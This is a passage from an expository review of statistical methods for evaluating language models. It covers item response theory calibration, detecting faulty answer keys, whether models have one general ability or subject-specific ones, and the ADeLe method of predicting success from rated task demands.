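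Other trials suggest that adaptive selection is most useful when the test is very short. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used it to follow models during training, with a fixed number of questions and a bank calibrated on 102 models. Scores varied less between successive training checkpoints than with random questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. With 25 questions, the advantage was 4% to 21%. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Since a map needs about 100 questions per task family, its makers may gain little from adaptive selection.

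### How many models it takes to calibrate an item

All these savings depend on a well-calibrated bank. For human exams, calibration often requires hundreds of responses per item, according to *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026). Benchmarks, by contrast, tend to have thousands of items and perhaps a few dozen models to answer them.

The information formula can also show how precisely the models' answers pin down an item's difficulty. Suppose researchers know the models' abilities exactly, and the abilities follow a bell curve. For an item of medium difficulty and discrimination 1.5, 12 models give a standard error in the difficulty of about 0.46. The 95% interval is 1.8 units wide, which is more than the distance between the 50% and 90% boundaries. With 100 models the standard error falls to 0.16, and with 200 to 0.11. Very hard and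 very easy items need more models, because fewer models have abilities near their difficulty.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined the problem by simulation. Nobody knows the true difficulty of a real benchmark question, so they took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial answers, and checked whether standard tools could recover the values they had put in. They did this under 18,000 conditions, with three IRT models and four estimation tools:

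- Marginal maximum likelihood looks for the most probable item properties while averaging over an assumed spread of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large number of plausible sets of values.
- Variational inference replaces that sampling with a faster approximation.
- A "pseudo-Siamese" network uses one neural network for the models and another for the items, and feeds their outputs into the IRT formula.

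Jiang and colleagues found that classical tools can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Tools that can handle large benchmarks can give unreliable estimates of item properties, and even unreliable rankings, when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common with language models, since they come in families and sizes whose abilities bunch together.

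Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced the pseudo-Siamese network in *Lost in Benchmarks?* and used it to estimate four properties of each of 41,871 items from only 12 models' answers, each marked right or wrong. The network predicted unseen answers correctly 80% of the time, against 71% to 72% for traditional IRT methods, so it clearly found a real pattern in the answers. Its perfect score for ranking stability is only slightly better than the 0.97 that most of the other methods scored, because 12 models form 66 pairs and 0.97 means that a single pair changed places. The researchers checked the item properties by re-estimating them from random subsets of the items, and the correlations with the original values ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. But they used the same 12 models' answers every time, so they didn't test whether 12 different models would have given the same difficulties.

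Other attempts with few models have failed more visibly. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used 15 models, though it cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model. Its two-parameter fit did not converge and produced difficulties from −32 to 25. The one-parameter fit converged and preserved the ranking of the models. In the simulations of *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the one-parameter model needed at least 64 test-takers to recover its values accurately from right-or-wrong answers. The two-parameter model had large errors with few test-takers and became competitive only at 128.

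*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that item discriminations varied about tenfold within each of its eight benchmarks. A one-parameter model assumes that all items discriminate equally, so a map based on one would misplace the 90% boundary for many items.

With enough models, question difficulties become reproducible. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated MMLU's 14,042 questions separately on two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. However, the 1,000 models cover only 50 combinations of family and size, so each group contained close relatives of the models in the other. The result shows that the difficulties are stable for this population, but it is much weaker evidence that they would hold for a new kind of model.

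The number of models a bank needs depends on what it is used for. A dozen may be enough to rank models that are far apart in ability, because errors in individual items partly cancel out over thousands of questions. Estimating how hard a particular item is, or how steeply success falls off, takes something like 100 to 200 models, preferably not all related.

### Getting more out of each model

Researchers who can't find more models can try to learn more from each one. On a multiple-choice question, many models assign a probability to every option, and a model that gives the right option 95% differs from one that gives it 40%, even if both choose it. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response IRT fits these probabilities and right-or-wrong answers together in a two-parameter model. In their simulations, the error in the item properties shrank with the square root of the number of models, so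 halving it took four times as many models. When they started with 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities helped slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers.

When Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that supplied probabilities and added some that supplied only right-or-wrong answers, the estimates at first got worse, because the method gives the noisier answers equal weight. How much probabilities help also depends on how noisy they are in practice, and the researchers chose that noise level for the simulation instead of measuring it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports that two models with probabilities are enough to calibrate a one-parameter bank almost perfectly, but this result also comes from simulated answers.

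The most capable models often don't supply these probabilities, which limits the method's use. Some companies don't release them, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no simple probability for each option at the outset. The method also scores answers differently. A model that gives the right option a 60% probability counts as 0.6 correct, whereas right-or-wrong scoring counts it as fully correct. Takayama and Shimizu had both kinds of data for 22 models, and right-or-wrong scoring tended to give higher ability estimates. Users receive an answer, not a probability, so a map for them should predict whether answers will be right or wrong.

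Their analysis of MMLU also shows that some subjects may have no clear boundary to map. The average discrimination was 1.93 in high-school government and politics but 0.16 in high-school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, meaning stronger models did no better on them than weaker ones. For an item with the average discrimination, the 50% and 90% boundaries are about 0.7 units apart in politics and about 8 units apart in mathematics, and no two models differ in ability by 8 units. Most of these models are old and answered without written reasoning, which probably hurt them most in mathematics, so a bank calibrated on current models might look quite different.

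### Faulty items

Wrong answer keys are especially damaging to a competence map because the map then shows errors that the model didn't make. If five of 100 easy questions have the wrong key, a model that answers all 100 correctly scores 95%.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use IRT to find benchmark questions whose answer keys are probably wrong. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and fitted a four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit on the success rate of even a very strong model. For each question they compared two explanations, one in which strong models approach 100% agreement with the key and one in which they approach 0%. If the second fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often, and the key is probably wrong. One question they found was about Japanese business etiquette,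 and the answer marked as better included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

GPT-5.4, drawing on assessments from several other strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. Much simpler methods come close. Counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the answer key gave 91.5%. If strong models share a misconception, both the method and the judge may mark a correct answer key as wrong. A question that every strong model gets wrong is among the most important things a map could show a user, so people should check flagged items before deleting them.

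### Ranking models and predicting their success

Short tests are good at telling models apart. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 40 items were enough to distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. A test of that length may be all a company needs to choose between two models or to check whether an update has made its model worse.

A user who wants to know whether she can rely on a model for tax questions needs its success rate on them, which an adaptive test is poorly designed to measure. She can safely delegate the questions that the model nearly always gets right, but these give the least information about its ability, so an adaptive test asks few of them when it has more informative items to choose from. Before their test began, Li and colleagues also removed items on which success had little to do with a model's overall score, as well as every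 item that more than 95% of models got right. A map's estimate that a model gets 90% or 99% of easy questions right then depends on the shape of the item response curve, because there are hardly any easy questions to check it against.

The models of 2023 often failed questions that people found easy, and an adaptive test could miss almost all of these failures. Zheng and colleagues recognise this danger in medicine, where a model may solve a complicated case but lack a basic piece of safety knowledge. They suggest a set of safety and basic questions that every model must pass, whatever its estimated ability.

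The makers of a map could do something similar in each task family by testing the boundary they intend to publish. They would draw ordinary questions at random from those marked 90% safe on the map and count the errors. If a model gets 29 out of 29 right, they can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 90%. But a model with a true rate of 95% would pass this test less than a quarter of the time, so a fair test would need more questions and allow some errors. Either test needs IRT only to decide which questions to draw.

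## Whether a model has one ability or a separate one for each subject

Mapping a model's reliability separately for each task family takes about 100 questions per family. This is only worthwhile if the model's strengths differ between families by more than measurement error. If a model that is good at tax were always about equally good at chemistry and contracts, researchers could place it on a single scale and estimate its performance in each subject from the difficulty of the questions. Several studies have looked for such a single ability in language models, and most have found something like it. But some models with nearly the same overall score differ widely in particular subjects.

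### A formula with several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker several abilities instead of one:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+\dots+a_k\theta_k-d)}}$$

Here $\theta_1$ to $\theta_k$ are the abilities, and $a_1$ to $a_k$ are weights for how much the item depends on each. The test-taker has an even chance of success when the weighted sum of the abilities equals $d$. A question about interest on a late payment might have weights of 1.5 on law and 0.5 on arithmetic, with $d=0$. A model with an ability of 0.5 in law and 0 in arithmetic has a weighted sum of 0.75, and so a 68% chance of success. A model with −0.5 in law and 3 in arithmetic has the same weighted sum, and so the same chance.

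In this formula, a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. That assumption is doubtful for questions where misreading one clause ruins the answer, however good the arithmetic. Other versions multiply together a separate probability for each ability, but they are harder to fit.

The bifactor model is a special case that suits a map well:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_0g+a_s\theta_s-d)}}$$

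A model's general ability $g$ affects its performance on every item. Its specific ability $\theta_s$ affects only items in subject $s$, and measures how much better or worse the model does in that subject than $g$ predicts. Tax needs its own row on the map if models' specific abilities in tax differ from zero by more than measurement error. If all the specific abilities are close to zero, one scale is enough.

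Researchers can assign items to subjects in advance or infer the abilities from the scores, which is risky when data are scarce. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried the second approach in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), using a table of benchmark scores with only 6% of its cells filled. Repeated runs produced different abilities until the researchers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new releases of a model tend to improve on old ones. With both assumptions, four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one did. This result is weaker evidence about differences among models, however, because the test-takers included people, who find some visual puzzles easy and science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern.

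### Looking for a general factor

If one ability determines performance in every subject, models that do well in one subject will do well in the others. Researchers start from the correlations between benchmarks across models. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and if that sum captures a large share of the variation, this suggests a general factor. With $k$ benchmarks that all correlate at $r$, the share is $(1+(k-1)r)/k$. For five benchmarks, it is 20% if they are uncorrelated and 90% if they correlate at 0.875.

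*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical in tests of human cognition. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

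The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covered a broader set of benchmarks. Epoch AI compared its components with those from random data of the same shape, and only the first clearly stood out, while the second was borderline. Models that scored high on the second component were good at long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced maths for their general level, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

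Some of this general factor comes from the choice of models. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, so analysing them together raises the correlations. In Krakauer's data, the first component on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but a figure that depends heavily on the gap between old and new models is not a reliable guide for a user choosing between this year's models.

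The number of abilities a study finds can also depend on its statistical method. In a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor largely stands in for model size. A statistical model that included size and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve produced two large factors instead, which accounted for 41% and 36%. The curve alone, without size, gave almost the same split, so the change seems to come mostly from the curve.

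A more direct check is to remove the general factor and look at what remains, called the residuals. If models that do unexpectedly well on one chemistry question also do unexpectedly well on other chemistry questions, they probably have a separate ability in chemistry.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a Stanford student project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, examines whether those areas reflect separate abilities. They used 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions, after dropping 85 that every model got wrong. They concluded that the exam measures a single general factor.

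Their main evidence is a statistic called omega, which came out at 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\omega = \frac{(\sum\lambda)^2}{(\sum\lambda)^2+\sum(1-\lambda^2)}$$

Each $\lambda$ is the strength of an item's link to the general factor. The omega value is very weak evidence for a single ability, because the formula has no term for subject abilities and so can't detect them. With 428 items, the squared sum is also much larger than the other terms, so omega would still be 0.98 if every item had a weak link of 0.3.

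The residuals are better evidence for a single ability. After Sharma and colleagues removed the general factor, questions from the same subject were no more closely related than questions from different subjects. But models answered only 17% of the questions correctly on average, and lucky guesses could have hidden real differences between subjects. In the four largest subjects, a model's ability in the subject correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with its overall ability. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that subject scores add little. But a correlation of 0.85 leaves 28% of the variation unexplained, and they can't tell how much of that is real differences and how much is measurement error.

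*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. It compared six possible structures for the abilities of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and favoured the bifactor model. It also tested how well each structure distinguished right answers from wrong ones in data it had not been fitted to, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single ability scored 0.87, a separate ability for each benchmark 0.90, and the bifactor model 0.91. A single ability therefore predicts answers well, and adding specific abilities improves the predictions a little on average.

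That small average gain is uneven across benchmarks. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. With the general factor removed, reliability was 0.68 for following instructions and 0.62 for maths, but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. These figures come from samples of each benchmark's questions, so longer tests should be more reliable. Instruction-following is probably distinct because developers train for it directly. In this data, the ability specific to it rose sharply with instruction training and hardly changed with model size.

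Benchmark names are a poor guide to which abilities are separate. Hardy and colleagues found that some of their structures still fitted well after they shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark. BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes many kinds of task, had almost no signal of its own. A map would work better if each family contained one clearly defined kind of task.

### Four abilities on Brazil's entrance exam

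ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam, has 45 questions in each of four sections. The education authority publishes the difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameter of every question, which it estimates from candidates' answers. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, used these official values to put ten language models on the same scale as the candidates. They then fitted a three-parameter model with four abilities, one per section, to the candidates' answers and scored the language models on that too. Four of the ten are in this table:

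| Model | Overall accuracy | Maths | Natural sciences | Human sciences | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94% | 2.68 | 2.64 | 2.79 | 2.32 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75% | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.42 | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.80 | −0.56 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 have almost the same overall accuracy, but their abilities in maths are about two standard deviations apart. GPT-4o got 13 of 44 maths questions right and DeepSeek R1 got 30. That difference is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Their overall accuracy would not have helped anyone choose between them for maths.

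The study's smaller differences in ability deserve less trust. In languages, o1 has an ability of 1.99 and o3-mini 1.38, but o1 got only four more questions right. Estimates near the guessing level look even less reliable. In maths, Llama 4 Scout got 12 questions right and the larger Maverick got 14, yet Scout's ability is 0.80 and Maverick's is −0.62. A reversal of 1.4 standard deviations on so few correct answers is hard to trust, even though IRT gives different credit for different questions. Taschetto and Fileto give no standard errors to help readers judge these estimates.

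The study also does not establish that the exam measures four abilities. The researchers took the four sections as given and left it to future work to test whether four abilities fit the data better than one. Their joint model changed no ability estimate by more than 0.12 compared with scoring each section on its own, so someone mapping reliability could use four ordinary IRT scales and get almost the same results.

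### How a strong correlation can hide a weak spot

The findings from Humanity's Last Exam and ENEM seem to conflict, but a general factor across many models is compatible with a large gap within one of them. The four models and all the scores in this table are invented:

| Invented model | History | Law | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| B | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| C | 70% | 75% | 65% |
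| D | 95% | 90% | 60% |

The correlation is 0.99 between history and law, 0.96 between law and maths, and 0.92 between history and maths. The first principal component explains 97% of the variation, so a researcher would report one dominant general factor. Yet model D, the best overall, gets 5% of history questions wrong and 40% of maths questions. Someone who had relied on it for history and law would not expect so many errors in maths, and would get better maths answers from model C.

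The correlations are high because A is so much worse than D at everything, so they show little about D's own strengths and weaknesses. They are also unaffected by any weakness that all the models share. If every maths score fell by ten points, each correlation would stay the same, even though using any of the models for maths would be riskier.

A general factor is an even weaker guide to subjects that nobody has tested. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same whether models had one deep ability or developers were working on many separate abilities at once. Claude's mixed profile is slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a high general score is little reason to expect a model to do well on an unusual task that developers have not worked on.

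### How finely to divide a map

Exam boards face the same choice when they decide whether to report a score for each part of a test. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer this approximation:

$$V = 1.15 + 0.51r_1 - 0.67r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of the part score, and $r_2$ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for measurement error. If $V$ is above 1, the part score predicts future performance on that part better than the total score does. A part that is very similar to the rest of the test has to be very reliable to be worth reporting:

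| Correlation with the rest of the test | Reliability needed | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 115 |

The last column uses the standard formula for lengthening a test, starting from a reliability of 0.58 for 20 questions. That figure comes from one part of a Dutch university exam analysed in *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (Meijer, Boevé and colleagues, 2017). The numbers for language models will differ, and closely matched models will need more questions than a group that ranges from very weak to very strong. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Correcting for measurement error would raise both correlations, so many task families probably belong in the lower half of the table.

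Meijer and colleagues also report a rule of thumb from earlier research that scores based on fewer than ten questions almost never add anything, and that useful ones need at least about 20 questions on a distinct subject. Maps of language models can easily have too few questions per ability to meet this standard. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and estimated them for 41 models. The results were unstable for abilities with fewer than ten questions. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks, and for 14 of those, the models' rankings were at least moderately consistent across benchmarks.

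Even those 14 may not be separate abilities, since a model that is good at all mathematics would also rank consistently. Zhang and colleagues report that their 35 abilities predicted answers to unseen questions far better than a single ability, which did no better than chance. But they gave all the unseen questions the same difficulty, so with a single ability, a model's predicted chance of success was the same on every one. The 35 labels may have helped mainly by showing which questions were hard.

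With 1,000 questions per model, a map could cover ten broad subjects with 100 questions each or 50 narrower ones with 20 each. The second map is more detailed, but its success rates are much less certain. It is safer to start with about ten subjects and split one only when its halves clearly differ. If a model gets 45 of 50 algebra questions right and 35 of 50 geometry questions, the gap is 2.6 times its standard error, which is a good reason to split them. If the scores are 42 and 38, the gap is only one standard error, and the two should stay together. About one in 20 such splits can be expected to look real by luck, so each new subject needs a second test on fresh questions.

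## ADeLe: predicting success from rated task demands

Even if a map has a separate row for tax, a user with a tax question still has to work out how hard it is. IRT can't estimate the difficulty of a new question, because it needs answers from many test-takers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimate difficulty from the question's wording instead. Their method, ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), rates how much of each of 18 abilities a question demands and compares the ratings with a model's abilities. It is the most developed attempt so far at a competence map that people can read. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under the same title. Lexin Zhou, the first author, also led the 2024 study of errors on easy-looking questions.

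### Rating what a question demands

The ratings come from 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover general abilities, such as understanding text, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of everyday life and of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. "Volume" is the time a competent person would need, so ten simple additions in one question have more volume than a single addition, even though the mathematics is no harder. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or on the web. A 19th number, "unguessability", is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

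Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 and above" and gives three example questions for each level. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for reasoning about other minds and level 0 for reasoning about numbers.

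The levels have an intended meaning. At level $l$, a group of $10^l$ people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who can answer correctly. If a share $p$ of people can answer, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10^l} = 0.95$$

This gives a $p$ of about 26% at level 1, 0.3% at level 3 and 0.003%, or three people in 100,000, at level 5. Actual ratings follow this scale only loosely. For example, both the AI rater and a human panel gave a 5 for social-science knowledge to a question about how to serve court papers on a university, although lawyers are far more common than three in 100,000.

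GPT-4o, the AI rater, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people independently rated a small sample, then agreed on a joint rating for each question. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good, GPT-4o scored 0.86 against the joint ratings, while the five people averaged 0.83 among themselves before conferring.

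### From ratings to an ability profile

To profile a model, Zhou and colleagues run it on the questions. For each of the 18 demands, they plot its success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. That does not make it safe to rely on at level 4, where it would be right only a little more than half the time.

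The ability estimate is more stable than an average score. Llama correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions behind that curve. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability estimate would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

If a question demands both level-4 logic and level-5 chemistry, a wrong answer is poor evidence about the model's logic. Ideally, each curve would use only questions that make a single demand, but such questions hardly exist. Researchers can't test every combination either, since 18 demands with six levels each can combine in about 100 trillion ways. Zhou and colleagues compromise with what they call a dominant slice. To measure success at level 2 of one demand, they keep questions rated 2 on that demand and no higher than 2 on any other. In their worked example, three questions are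 rated 2 for identifying relevant information. They keep one about population, because its other ratings are all 0 or 1, and drop the other two, because one has a 3 on another demand and one has a 5.

This rule allows ties, so a question rated 4 for both logic and mathematical knowledge counts towards both curves. A model that fails it for lack of knowledge therefore loses marks in logic too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on which demands happen to occur together in their questions. Some curves are also based on few questions. The one for reasoning about other minds has only about 300, of which 13 are at level 5.

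ADeLe differs from IRT mainly in where its scale comes from. In IRT, adding new models to the data can change every difficulty and every ability. ADeLe takes difficulty from the rubrics and uses one model's answers at a time, so GPT-4o's profile does not depend on which other models were tested. The ADeLe Team criticise Epoch AI's index because its scale can shift whenever new models and benchmarks are added. ADeLe's own scale would still change if someone rewrote the rubrics, and the profiles could change with a different rater or a different set of questions.

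An older relative of IRT comes closer to ADeLe. The linear logistic test model, from 1973, calculates an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its demands:

$$b = w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 + \dots + w_kq_k$$

Here $q_1$ to $q_k$ are the item's demands, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_k$ set how much each demand adds to the difficulty. This model can also estimate the difficulty of a question nobody has answered yet. But it gives each test-taker only one ability, and it estimates the weights from the whole group of test-takers, so the weights can change when the group does.

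### Comparing a profile with a question

Zhou and colleagues use four abilities instead of 18 to illustrate how to use a profile. A model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is given a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The last column of this table applies the Rasch formula to the gap between each ability and the matching demand, as if that demand were the only one.

| | Ability | Demand | Gap | Chance of success on this demand alone |
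|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low. A model with a 4 in that ability, or a version of the question with a demand of 2, would raise the lowest chance from 12% to 50%.

This reading works when one demand is far out of reach, but it doesn't give a reliable overall probability because it doesn't specify how to combine the four chances. The supplement to the *Nature* version tests several kinds of average. In this example, ignoring the term for guessing, the ordinary average is 67% and the geometric mean is 52%. Both are above 50% on a question the model should fail, because the three easy demands outweigh the impossible one. Multiplying the chances gives a more sensible 7%, but the result can be too low when there are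 many demands. A model with a 95% chance on each of 18 demands would get only a 40% chance overall, even though it has more than enough ability for each one.

Profiles are more convincing when they explain results that seem to contradict each other. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model is nearly perfect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It gets 62% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13% on the hard half. People could cite these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. According to the ratings, GSM8K demands little reasoning, the easy olympiad problems are mostly around level 3, and many more of the hard ones are at level 4. The model's abilities lie in the range from level 3 to level 4, where its success rate falls fastest.

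The ratings, like the results of Hardy and colleagues, suggest that benchmark names are bad labels for the rows of a map. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with what their questions demand, and by its criteria found no overlap for nine of them. For instance, a civil service exam that supposedly tests logic also requires a good deal of knowledge.

### Telling successes from failures

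ADeLe's main predictions come from a separate predictor that Zhou and colleagues trained for each of 15 models, not from the profile. The 15 are OpenAI models, Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's imitations of R1. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It takes a question's 19 numbers and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly.

Two measures show how good these probabilities are. The first, AUROC, measures how well a predictor tells successes from failures. If we pick at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. In the first section's example, a model answered 100 questions at each of three difficulties and got 82, 50 and 18 right. A map of those three success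 rates has an AUROC of 0.78. If all 300 questions had the same difficulty, the same map would score 0.5, so AUROC depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The questions in ADeLe run from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and a user whose questions are all alike can expect less help from the predictor.

Calibration error measures whether the percentages can be taken at face value. Researchers sort the predictions into bands, compare the average prediction in each band with the actual success rate, and average the gaps:

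$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar p_k - \bar y_k\right|$$

Here $n_k$ of the $N$ questions fall in band $k$, $\bar p_k$ is their average predicted probability, and $\bar y_k$ is the share the model got right. If the average predicted probability for 100 questions is 80% and the model gets 70 right, the gap is 0.10. A predictor needs to do well on both measures, because one that gives every question the model's average score can have a calibration error of zero without helping the user decide which answers to doubt.

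Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with two predictors that work directly from the question's text: an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained for the purpose, and a random forest that uses numerical summaries of the words. They tested all three on new questions from tasks in the training data, on tasks left out of that data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table shows AUROC, with calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

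| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word summaries | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

The *Nature* version has almost identical results for ADeLe, with AUROCs of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, although two captions in its supplement seem to swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks.

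On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model distinguishes successes from failures as well as ADeLe does. ADeLe does better on unfamiliar questions, which are the harder and more useful test. Once the ratings exist, training an ADeLe predictor for one model takes four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama predictor.

The word summaries did worse than guessing on new benchmarks. This can happen when researchers leave out a hard benchmark, because the predictor then learns from easier questions and overestimates success on the hard ones. The calibration figures seem to pool all 20 benchmarks, so predictions that are too high on one benchmark and too low on another may partly cancel out. The calibration error on tax questions, for example, could therefore be larger than the overall 0.04.

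The averages hide a larger drop for models that reason at length before answering. GPT-4o's AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while o1's fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and the larger DeepSeek models had drops similar to o1's. Today's leading models also reason before answering, so 0.71 is probably a better guide than 0.84 to what a user could expect on unfamiliar work.

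Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method, which the company's researchers helped develop, is about 88% accurate in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will do on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were right. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

### What the predictions would be worth to a user

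We can convert an AUROC into rates of over-reliance and under-reliance if we assume that the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose the user accepts every answer above a cut-off that makes the two rates equal. With an AUROC of 0.84, she accepts 24% of the wrong answers and refuses 24% of the right ones. Both rates rise to 32% with an AUROC of 0.75 and to 35% with 0.71.

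On these questions, o1 is right 84% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, a user relying on a predictor with an AUROC of 0.71 accepts about 600, and 9% of those are wrong, compared with 16% if she accepted them all. She avoids about 100 wrong answers but also rejects almost 300 right ones. Rejecting that many right answers makes sense if a wrong one could get her sued, but not if she is looking for a recipe.

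These figures assume that she follows the predictor exactly. Zhou and colleagues report no trial with users, and say only that profiles may help people predict where a model will succeed. Few people would rate their own question on 18 rubrics, so a program would have to rate it and show them a single probability. People may not use that probability well.

### How much the 18 ratings add

Zhou and colleagues also tested a much cruder method, which did surprisingly well. They asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained predictors on that one rating. These predictors had an average AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks, well below ADeLe's 0.84, but 0.70 on new benchmarks, where ADeLe scored 0.75. For the largest DeepSeek model, they scored 0.71 on new benchmarks and ADeLe scored 0.70. ADeLe was better calibrated, with an average error of 0.04 on new benchmarks compared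 with 0.09. But for the models most like today's, there is only weak evidence that 18 ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better than a single rating does.

Some of ADeLe's success also comes from features that have little to do with skill. Volume, atypicality and unguessability alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks, because models tend to fail on long, unusual, open-ended questions. Leaving these three features out lowered ADeLe's scores only slightly, to 0.83 and 0.73, which suggests that the other ratings contain much of the same information.

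Six of the 19 numbers predicted success on new benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.74, nearly as well as all 19. The six were unguessability and the demands for mathematical knowledge, logical reasoning, abstraction, identifying relevant information, and recognising what one doesn't know. A map with six rows would be much easier to read than one with 18. But Zhou and colleagues are reluctant to recommend such a subset, because the most useful ratings differed between model families and might differ again on other benchmarks.

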